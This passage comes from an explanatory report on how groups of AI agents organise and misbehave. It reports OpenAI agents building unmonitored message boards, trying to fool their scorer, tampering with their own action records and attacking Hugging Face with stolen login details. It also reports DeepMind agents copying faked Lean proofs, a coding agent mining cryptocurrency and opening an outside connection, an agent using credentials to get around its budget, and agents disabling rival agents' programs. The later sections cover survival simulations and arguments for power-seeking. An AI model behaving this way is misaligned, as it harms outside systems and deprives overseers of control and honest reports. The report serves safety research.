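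On average, the teams achieved more of the business goal than single agents but followed the model's ethical guidelines less closely. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap came from single agents refusing more often, but the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers excluded refusals. Another model did the scoring, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from teams found the same gap.

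Shen and colleagues give two main explanations. First, dividing the work gives each agent a narrow problem, such as cutting costs, and the agent may overlook constraints that apply to the whole project. Second, the team works around agents that object. When an agent in the consultancy refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on.

The same agents can form a very cautious group or a reckless one, depending on what happens after one of them refuses a harmful job. Suppose each of ten agents independently refuses 30% of the time. If a single refusal stops the job, the group refuses 97% of the time. If the others can carry on without the agents that refuse, the job stops only when all ten refuse, which happens about six times in a million. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, so the difference between these two cases would be smaller in practice.

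The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict and used models that are no longer current, so the size of the gap may not apply to an ordinary team today. The agents in these organisations also had no aim besides their client's goal, which they served too well. They would therefore have scored better than the single agents on a measure like regret, which covers only how far a team falls short of its goal.

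## Two large agent groups that organised themselves in 2026

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave the agents their channels, partners or roles. In 2026, two larger groups did much more of their own organising. One was the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. The other was a group of 100 agents that Google DeepMind set to work on mathematical problems. A way of cheating spread in that group, and other agents tried to stop it.

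The fullest account of the OpenAI swarm is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning.

### A message board that nobody had planned

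From July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal system.

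The main message board began late on July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other agents had started a similar board about five hours before the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. OpenAI had wiped an older board on July 6, and new agents had built another within two days. So the practice didn't depend on any particular agent or on old messages.

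OpenAI's agents had done something similar in June. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how researchers found 18,000 posts by the agents on an obscure German wiki. The agents' task was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write to it, and used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

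These repetitions suggest that the models tend to behave this way, rather than that one group discovered it by chance. OpenAI says its agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. Training could have strengthened the habit if agents with a board scored higher, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

### A shared mistake

Within hours, agents on the board found a way to work out the answer to any task without solving it. They didn't submit these answers, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how each agent got its answer. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its answer this way, because they expected the scorer to notice.

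As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to get around the check, including by tampering with the records of their own actions.

The mistake was hard to correct because submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agent normally couldn't tell the others what happened. Agents tried to get around this by arranging for information to reach the board after their runs ended, and one attempt revealed part of how the scorer started. Working as a group helped the agents investigate their theory about the scorer, but it also led them all to rely on the same theory.

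### How the group organised its work

METR sorted the messages by simple text patterns. About 37,400 shared information or ideas, 19,300 asked questions or made requests, and 6,700 reported results. Only 3,800, less than 6% of these four kinds of message, were mainly about coordination, such as assigning, pausing or approving work.

An important coordinator arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as the founder but a much larger budget, and it asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent it a dossier of findings and unfinished projects because it could continue the research longer. The coordinator then skipped an inspection that the founder had already done.

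The founder mentored its successor without being told to. But the successor had the same task and probably ran the same model, so the founder may have had less to explain than a teacher with an unfamiliar student.

The successor thought too many agents were duplicating one another's work, and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from nearly 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as it slowed down and other coordinators became busier.

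Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, so the successor influenced more agents than it contacted directly. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the successor. With such a small sample, the true share could be from about one sixth to one half.

During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in roles they called "lanes". At least two agents assigned lanes, but some newcomers joined one that was already active. METR doesn't report how long agents stayed in their lanes, so it's unclear how fixed these roles became.

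The agents also developed rules for managing what they shared. They used HOLD to tell others to wait and VETO or STOP to block an action, and an "owner" was responsible for a file or project. In one team, an important file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another member had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only the owner was supposed to write there. It looked at what an agent had done in an earlier emergency, then announced a countdown. When nobody objected, it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it.

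The rules didn't always work well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another agent thought somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and hurried to change it back.

Some conventions spread by imitation. On July 9, an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it, but no other agent used it. Five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently. Other agents copied the practice, and METR counted about 19,500 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13.

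That day, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, which let others check who had sent them. At least 19 agents adopted the system within hours, although one of them acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

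Some experiments that could help the group required an agent to risk failing its own task. The successor assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent agreed but tried to delay for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it was already poisoned and had no score to lose, while the results could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent noted that it didn't want to waste its remaining budget, but it appears to have decided to go ahead.

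These recruiters looked for agents that were close to the end, even though selfish players in a repeated public goods game would hold back in the last round. Agents near the end had less to give up and were willing to take benefits to others into account.

Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing its own task. It could try an experiment that would end its run but raise the chance of success for 300 other agents by 0.1 percentage points each. On average, the group would gain 0.3 passes and lose 0.05. The agent itself would lose its chance of passing and gain nothing, so it would refuse if it cared only about its own score.

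Not every agent made the sacrifice. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run it on itself, but then estimated its chance of benefiting at less than 5% and its chance of ruining its task at perhaps more than 20%. It removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

Still, METR didn't notice agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. Free-riding was less tempting than in the public goods game, because sharing a discovery took little effort and one agent's success didn't reduce another's chances. The riskiest experiments are better evidence of a willingness to help. But the recruiters' main argument was probably false. If OpenAI had no check on how agents obtained their answers, poisoned agents could still have passed, and some may have given up a good score needlessly.

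### Why agents joined the attack

The founder had raised the possibility of getting access to a restricted dataset at Hugging Face, and other agents began looking for a way to do it. On July 11, one of them found a way into the company's systems. The main coordinator didn't plan the attack. The successor sent some related assignments but seemed to drop the effort when they didn't produce the intended results.

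Once the attack began, agents joined quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. About 700 agents joined in total. METR had a language model identify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason in the agent's transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
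| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

An agent could have several reasons for joining the attack, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Taken at face value, the classifications suggest that most agents joined because they saw a possible benefit for their own task, and only a quarter were responding to an assignment or division of labour. But agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

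The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Imitation is not among the reasons counted in the table, so the example set by other agents may have mattered more than the table suggests.

Open refusal was rare. One agent called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. A third asked the board whether it could email a real researcher to request data. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access, and the third agent obeyed. These agents had some limits and could enforce them on one another, but the limits didn't rule out the attack.

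METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning people about the misconduct. It found between three and six, and none of them went on to do it. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it. Others took their concerns to the board, and so reported the misconduct to the agents responsible for it.

### How stable the group was

The group stayed active for more than four days and continued through some changes of leadership. The founder passed its work to a successor, and new coordinators appeared when the attack began. Around 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 main attack coordinators that METR had identified. METR suspects that something outside the group ended their runs, but doesn't know what.

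Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. This doesn't show that the group would have broken up by itself. It also doesn't show how much the group depended on its coordinators, because so many other agents disappeared with them.

Some of the organisation survived. On July 13, another agent became an important coordinator and helped introduce signed messages. Agents that later found the board adopted the practice too.

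METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the group and how much was a distraction. It believes the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments needed one agent to end its run and others to record the result. But the group didn't find a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied.

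METR's evidence has other limits:

- OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and almost all of the transcripts came from July 7 or later. Earlier behaviour in training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems were out of scope.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR says that this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report says otherwise.
- METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. It often adopted the perspective of the agent it was studying, and METR worries that it exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.
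- About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it might have missed subtler ones.

The figures for participation and messages are therefore more reliable than the accounts of skilful teamwork. METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in its collection, so the collection probably includes nearly every agent that used the main board.

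### DeepMind's 100 mathematicians

DeepMind's agents had permission to work together. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the researchers wanted to see how a swarm collaborates, not whether it would cheat. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues published the study on September 3, 2026, according to the technology site tbreak.

All 100 agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions, but each had a different mathematical persona. Their job was to prove 71 statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The statements ranged from easy exercises to unsolved problems. The instructions required genuine proofs and warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the check and give no credit for it.

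The agents had a public forum, private messages and a shared library. When the checker accepted a proof, the system added it to the library and closed that problem to everyone else. The agents could therefore learn from one another's proofs, but they also competed for the remaining problems.

The run began at 11:18. By 12:15, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found that it could change the meaning of the symbols in a statement without the checker detecting it. This is like proving that every number is prime by first defining "prime" to mean "number". The agent saved the trick in its memory.

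Other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs in the library and copied them. Some also shared the method in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems, including some that no mathematician had solved.

Nine agents used the trick despite their instructions, and another five hesitated but later used it too. Twenty-four refused and objected, and 62 never noticed what was happening. Among the 38 agents that knew about the trick, objectors outnumbered cheaters 24 to 14.

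The five converts were under growing pressure. Suppose the cheaters closed the remaining problems at a steady rate and in random order. An honest agent that starts on an open problem *s* minutes after the trick appears, and needs *T* minutes to prove it, finishes before the cheaters with probability

$$1 - \frac{T}{27-s}$$

as long as it can finish within the 27 minutes. A nine-minute proof has a 67% chance at the start, a 50% chance after nine minutes, and no chance after 18. Each false proof therefore made honest work on the remaining problems less likely to pay off.

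The instructions did little to counter this pressure. An agent whose false proof was rejected got zero credit, the same as an honest agent that failed to find a proof or finished too late. Agents could see in the library that the checker was accepting false proofs, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

### The agents that objected

Nobody had asked the agents to police one another. One agent lost a difficult problem to a rival, looked in the library to see how the rival had done it, and found the false proof. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) reports that the agent warned others, filed formal complaints and stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity.

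Another agent tested the trick privately and found that it worked, but didn't use it. It posted a public warning, reported the flaw and left the simulation. Other agents demanded that the organisers take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed ways to repair the checker, and Clark notes that these included two of the converts, who had exploited the flaw themselves.

The objectors couldn't stop the cheating because they had no way to remove false proofs, block other agents, reopen problems or impose penalties. They could send complaints to a feedback channel, but the researchers read it only after the run. The study calls this "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity" and proposes giving such groups rules and sanctions of their own.

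That conclusion may be too generous to the agents. At least one objector guessed that the researchers were testing the agents' honesty, which gave it a reason to object even if it otherwise would not have. The agent that lost a difficult problem also had a personal reason to complain, so its objection may reflect concern for honest mathematics, resentment at losing, or both.

Warning others also carries a risk, because a public message that explains a trick can teach it to agents that didn't know it. It is unclear from the press accounts whether this happened, but private messages reportedly helped the method spread.

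The Next Web and tbreak both report that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs, which makes it less likely that one unusual agent caused it. Neither reports the number of runs or how much the proportions varied. The figures above come from the first run that the study describes.

### Why the two groups behaved differently

| | OpenAI's agents | DeepMind's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,200 on the main board | 100 |
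| Period described | More than four days | 85 minutes |
| Channel | Improvised by the agents | Provided by the researchers |
| Instructions | Each agent had its own task and could use only one specified flaw | Work together and give genuine proofs |
| Effect of one agent's success on the others | Could help them | Closed a problem to them |
| Visibility to other agents | Anyone who found the board could read it | Everyone could see accepted proofs |
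| Visibility to people | No one intervened until after the attack began | Researchers read complaints after the run |
| Dissent | A few refusals and limits, but no warning to people | 24 agents objected |

One possible explanation is that the open channels in DeepMind's experiment encouraged dissent, while a secret board encouraged agents to go along with the group. The study makes part of this argument. The Indian Express quotes it as saying that removing agents' legitimate channels "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels". The study also recommends giving agents channels that people can monitor.

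OpenAI's agents built channels when they had none, both on the internal board and on the German wiki. But most of the tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments never used the main board, perhaps because they didn't find it or could solve their tasks alone. DeepMind didn't test a group without channels, so its study can't show that removing them would have made cheating worse.

Agents in this run both learned to make false proofs and discovered the cheating through the shared library. The Next Web argues that cutting off communication wouldn't have prevented the cheating and would only have stopped agents from noticing it. The first cheater could have used the trick alone, but without the library, each of the others would have had to discover it independently.

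Different incentives could explain much of the contrast, even if both groups had used the same channel. On OpenAI's board, a new way to cheat was potentially useful to every agent, and the victims were outside the group. In DeepMind's experiment, each false proof took a problem away from the other agents. An agent with no general rule against cheating might still object when cheating harms it, and join in when it benefits.

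Another difference is that DeepMind gave its agents a feedback channel, so they could report misconduct by sending a message. OpenAI's agents had no obvious equivalent, although they didn't look for one. The groups also used different models, and playing a mathematician at a conference may encourage more concern about honesty than being tested on breaking into software.

The shares of agents that cheated aren't comparable either. OpenAI's figure of more than 90% covers only agents that were already on a board used mostly for cheating. DeepMind's 14% covers every agent in the experiment, including 62 that didn't know about the trick. If OpenAI started at least 10,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 7% of them, but that figure is also misleading because most of these agents never had the same opportunity.

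A better comparison would give the same model the same tasks and change one condition at a time. Researchers could vary whether a group has an open channel and whether a problem stays available to everyone after it is solved. They could then see whether dissent comes from the channel, from the rivalry, or from a working way to report misconduct.

These two cases also can't show how often large groups organise themselves against their instructions. Anderson counts three prominent multi-agent safety incidents in the past year, including one in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing an open-source maintainer to accept malware. But nobody has published a count of the large groups that had a similar opportunity and stayed on task.

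## Whether agents gather resources without limit

OpenAI's agents took login details and gained access to another company's machines, neither of which was part of their task. Reports of such behaviour often treat three things with different causes as one.

Overuse happens when agents clog or exhaust a system they are allowed to use, as the agents in GovSim did when they emptied the lake. Taking resources as a means to a task happens when an agent tries to finish a job by obtaining something that nobody gave it. Runaway growth happens when the resources an agent gains let it gain more, without limit. The first two can do a lot of damage without runaway growth.

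### A queue that nobody could use

In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system that could handle limited traffic. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Each agent may have had a sensible reason to send requests so often. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random. An agent that doubles its rate raises its share of the slots from 10% to 18%. If all ten double their rates, each still gets 10% and the system has twice the traffic. Copies of one model are especially likely to do this all at once.

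The figures come from a single run. They don't show how many jobs the system would have accepted with less traffic, so the evidence of waste is clearer than the evidence of damage. No agent stockpiled anything, so this was only overuse.

### What growth requires

Suppose an agent starts with *R*<sub>0</sub> units of some resource and spends everything it has on getting more. If each unit spent brings in *g* units, then after *t* rounds it has

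$$R_t = g^t R_0$$

as long as nothing limits it. Its holdings grow only if *g* is above 1.

| Holdings, starting from 1 | After 5 rounds | After 10 | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit brings in 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| Each unit brings in 1.1 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 6.73 | 117 |
| Each unit brings in 1.1, with a limit of 5 | 1.61 | 2.59 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that also works on its task needs a higher return. If it puts a fraction *f* of its holdings into gathering and uses up the rest on the task, its holdings grow only if *fg* is above 1. For example, an agent that spends half its holdings on the task has to double the other half every round to stay level.

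An operator's spending cap, a supplier that closes the account, or a shortage of customers can limit how much an agent gathers. The agent's goal can also set a limit. For example, an agent that has 50 units, needs 100 and gains 10% a round will have enough after eight rounds, and then has no use for more.

In the experiments described earlier, the larger models in the Energy Society had a return below 1 and shut down, while Claude Opus 5 grew in Vending-Bench by reinvesting its earnings. But making money was Claude's task, and the simulated vending machines could sell only a limited number of drinks.

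### Why almost any goal might call for resources

Worries about runaway resource seeking rest on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteracted this. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) use self-preservation as an example of instrumental convergence, since an agent that no longer exists can't work towards any goal.

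*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, expresses part of this argument mathematically. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. The paper shows that in many environments and for most possible goals, the optimal policy keeps more options open.

Suppose an agent can let somebody switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which leaves nine other outcomes within reach. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, the top-ranked outcome has a 90% chance of being among the nine. An agent that pursued its goal perfectly would therefore usually stay on, even though survival is not part of its goal. Money and computing power matter because they also put more outcomes within reach.

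One objection is that nobody builds language models by picking a goal at random and finding the optimal policy for it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, and the resulting model may be a set of habits. If a developer has rewarded a model thousands of times for finishing a job and stopping, we can learn little about what it will do next by counting the outcomes it could reach.

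Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár answered part of this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Many different goals would earn the same rewards in training, so training doesn't determine which one a model learns. They showed, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The argument no longer has to assume that goals are picked entirely at random, but it still assumes that the model has a goal and pursues it well.

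Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), accepts that the idea that agents seek power by default is partly true. But he doubts how much it can predict, because it's often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a large budget is worth more than a laboratory to some agents and less to others.

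Another reply is that an agent can take resources just because it notices they would help with its current task, even if it isn't optimal and has no lasting goal. This claim is weaker than the theorem, but researchers can test it.

### Taking what would help

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on seven office-like tasks, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team or submitting a job through a more privileged account. Some shortcuts involved tampering with shutdown or maintenance controls instead of taking resources. The agents used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

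The researchers also changed one condition at a time, with 210 runs for each:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent used the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

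The agents almost never used a shortcut that was allowed but useless, so they didn't take things just because they could. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised shortcut use from 4 to 37. This supports the weaker claim that agents take resources when they see a use for them.

In one run with the official procedure blocked, an agent running GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short. It moved exactly 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would reconcile the transfer later. An agent running GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the task unfinished. The GLM-5.1 agent committed a serious breach by moving credits without approval, but it wasn't hoarding, because it took only what it lacked.

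Models varied widely around the average. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none.

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) found even lower rates when seven models worked as administrators of a Linux computer. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. The corrected rates by model ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of Gemini's cases were probably confusion, because it could see the names of later jobs and started on them without instructions.

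Threatening to terminate agents that failed too many tests didn't raise the rate of overstepping, which was 1% with the threat alone and 2% without it. But as in the experiment with blocked procedures, agents overstepped more often when they were struggling. The rate was 1.0% when an agent finished within five turns and 8.7% when it needed 16 to 20.

The judge flagged every run in which Azarm and colleagues had told a model to acquire extra privileges, so it could recognise blatant cases. It may have missed subtler ones, and they checked only a sample of the tasks it had passed. Each run was also short, with ten tasks of at most 25 turns. The researchers suggest testing agents for days or weeks, since a short run wouldn't reveal control that an agent builds up gradually.

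### Computing power that nobody had offered

Some developers have described agents that took computing power from them without being asked to. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding agent called ROME, describes one such case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the servers used to train ROME. The developers first suspected a faulty setting or a break-in, but the traffic recurred across runs, and its timing matched times when the agent was running code.

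The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had opened a connection from the training system to an outside computer, which could have let somebody get around the firewall. It had also used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of the tasks or necessary to complete them.

The developers call this an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens behavior that earns a reward. Mining turns computing power into money, which is useful for many goals. The case is good evidence that an agent took computing power but weak evidence about why, because the developers don't report how much it mined, who would have received the coins, or what the agent might have done with them. A model that has seen many mining scripts in its training text could also run one without any plan for the money.

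In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) caught a smaller case early. They gave agents $500 per run to improve another model. In one run, an agent running Claude Opus 5 found the login details for its own model and used them to send requests, outside its budget, to about 14 models, most of which it was not allowed to use. It checked its balance before and after each request, apparently to see whether the requests cost it anything. A monitoring agent reported this, and the researchers stopped the run.

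By then the agent had made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents. That's trivial beside a budget of $500, but the checks suggest the agent was looking for a way around the budget rather than using the wrong account by mistake. Because the researchers stepped in, nobody knows whether it would have gone on to use the loophole heavily.

### Fighting over one server

Control over a machine is also a resource, and several agents may need the same machine for different purposes. In the experiment with rival programming languages, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs for each model.

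All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs. One agent planned to make its program report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's script would not shut it down.

Anthropic sorted the runs by whether one agent locked the others out, all but one gave up, or all three agreed to a truce. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in a lockout or were still unsettled after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In successful truces, agents often apologised. One running Opus 4.8 wrote, "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon." Agents also often removed their malicious code and asked for a person to step in.

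The 98% figure offers limited reassurance because it counts only how the runs ended. Some agents running Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. A more capable agent can seize control faster, so the other agents depend on it to give control back.

In some runs, agents running Mythos 5 settled the dispute with a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and dropped their own instructions, but their users might have wanted to choose between the conflicting instructions themselves.

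These agents seized control because each needed it for its own job. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they would have fought without the conflicting instructions.

### Survival when resources run short

An agent that needs a resource to stay alive has a stronger reason to take it from others. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tests this in a world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that search a grid for food. Agents used energy to move or wait, and died when it ran out. They could share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy.

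In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. GPT-4o agents attacked in 83.3% of trials, and agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83.3% of trials. An attack could only postpone death, since it moved energy between the agents without adding any.

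The prompt didn't tell the agents to survive, but it did say that they would die without energy and that they could "attack and kill other agents" to get it. It also gave them no other purpose and asked them to describe their "thoughts and feelings". The agents may therefore have been role-playing a survival story.

When the researchers added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, which corresponds to a drop from five attacks in six trials to one in six. They suggest that the aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it faded when survival was only a game. The drop could equally mean that the behaviour depended on how the model interpreted the scenario. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

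In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch a treasure from beyond a poisoned area that would soon kill them. Four models, including GPT-4o, obeyed in only a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed. Refusals may reflect a drive to survive, or a prediction that the agent would die before it could complete the task. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. All the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

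In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) made survival the stated goal. Four copies of one model each used one unit of power per turn and tried to last 13 turns. They could draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or 10 from a forbidden power grid. The prompt included a warning that the grid supplied hospitals and homes and that taking its power would harm people.

When power was scarce, all four agents could still survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. Agents running Qwen 2.5 72B instead used the forbidden grid 31.3 times per game on average. Agents running Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever used it, even when they were running out of power. For five of the 11 models, scarcity significantly changed how often agents used the grid. Almost no agent gave power to another.

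Scarcity can't fully explain the use of the grid, because Qwen's agents used it 19.7 times per game even when they started with enough power to survive. At 10 units each time, they took about 197 units, although four agents use only 52 in a whole game. The stated goal of survival may explain a reserve, but it can't justify one that large.

This comes closer to limitless gathering than anything in the office tasks. An agent's holdings can rise steadily, but the growth isn't runaway because the holdings don't help the agent gather faster. An agent with 100 units in store gets the same 10 units from its next visit to the grid as an agent with none.

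### Whether swarms grow more ambitious

Anderson argues that large groups of misbehaving agents will tend to develop larger aims than the agents they started from had. He credits the core of the argument to a post by Hu and Mallen. Most of the cases above lack a motive for gathering resources, but larger aims could provide one because they require more computing power and access.

In his account of how such groups form, an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to fail alone and so more likely to look for help. Suppose that 10 agents in 1,000 have ambitious goals and half of those 10 try to recruit others, while only 2% of the remaining 990 do. About 25 agents will then try to recruit, and 5 of them, or 20%, will be ambitious, compared with 1% of the whole population.

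Goals could also drift after a group has formed. An agent that happens to acquire a larger goal has more reason to win others over, so that goal may spread further. Finally, if operators keep shutting groups down, the survivors will be those that hide well and persist, and Anderson expects these to be the more ambitious ones.

Anderson acknowledges that the attack on Hugging Face gives this argument mixed support. The agents looked for one another mainly after getting stuck, as his account of how groups form predicts. But they were stuck because many of their tasks were impossible, and wanting to pass an impossible test isn't ambitious. Anderson answers that more capable agents will seldom get stuck on modest goals, so those looking for help will increasingly be the ambitious ones. That depends on operators giving capable agents only tasks they can do.

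The group showed no sign of drifting towards larger aims. It stayed focused on passing its cybersecurity tests, even after gaining access to another company's systems. Anderson calls this part of his argument more speculative, and says it's unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread them. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that it is currently easy to prevent misaligned ideas from spreading between agents.

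As evidence of selection, Anderson cites the message board that agents rebuilt after OpenAI had wiped an earlier one. But selection needs survivors that pass something on, and the new board didn't depend on the old messages. He suggests that future models could also learn from accounts of the incident in their training data, although he doesn't expect a large effect. A group can also be persistent without being ambitious, like the agents that had earlier spent days trying to pass one test.

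The narrow aim didn't protect Hugging Face, so even if agents' goals never grow, an operator has reason to worry about what the agents would take.

### Growth that pays for itself

Agents have overused resources and taken resources for a task, both in experiments and in real systems. None of the cases above shows runaway growth outside a simulation. ROME came closest to starting it, since mining turns computing power into money. For runaway growth, the agent would also have had to buy more computing power with the proceeds, mine with that too, and earn more than it spent each time.

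Masumori and Ikegami did see exponential growth in their simulated world. In one experiment, agents could use 150 units of energy to create offspring. Food was plentiful and each source gave 50 units, so an agent could replace that energy by finding a few sources, and its offspring could then do the same. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps, with hardly any deaths. However, the researchers had designed the world so that agents could gather more energy than they used, and had listed reproduction as one of the available actions.

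The researchers' budget limited the growth. Each new agent added to the cost of running the models, so the researchers used only the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini for this experiment and capped the population at 60 in later ones. Under the cap, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed put once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Models may therefore differ in whether they stop gathering when they have enough.

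An agent could also grow by improving itself and using the improved version to make further improvements. In one of Meng and colleagues' runs, the model Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve a copy of itself. The copy scored 56.3% on the full test, compared with 56.7% before, so there was no gain to build on. A single attempt with one model doesn't rule out such growth. The researchers also doubled the budget in four runs with stronger models, and none of the agents spent all of it.

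Short tests are also bad at detecting slow growth. An agent that added 2% a day to its holdings would have only 22% more after ten days, which an operator could easily attribute to a busy week. If nothing stopped it, after a year it would have nearly 1,400 times what it started with.

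## Which rules and incentives keep a group on its task

Some communities have shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals for centuries without exhausting them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the ones that lasted, everyone knew who was entitled to use the resource. The users, or people accountable to them, monitored how much each member took. Penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and most users could help change the rules.

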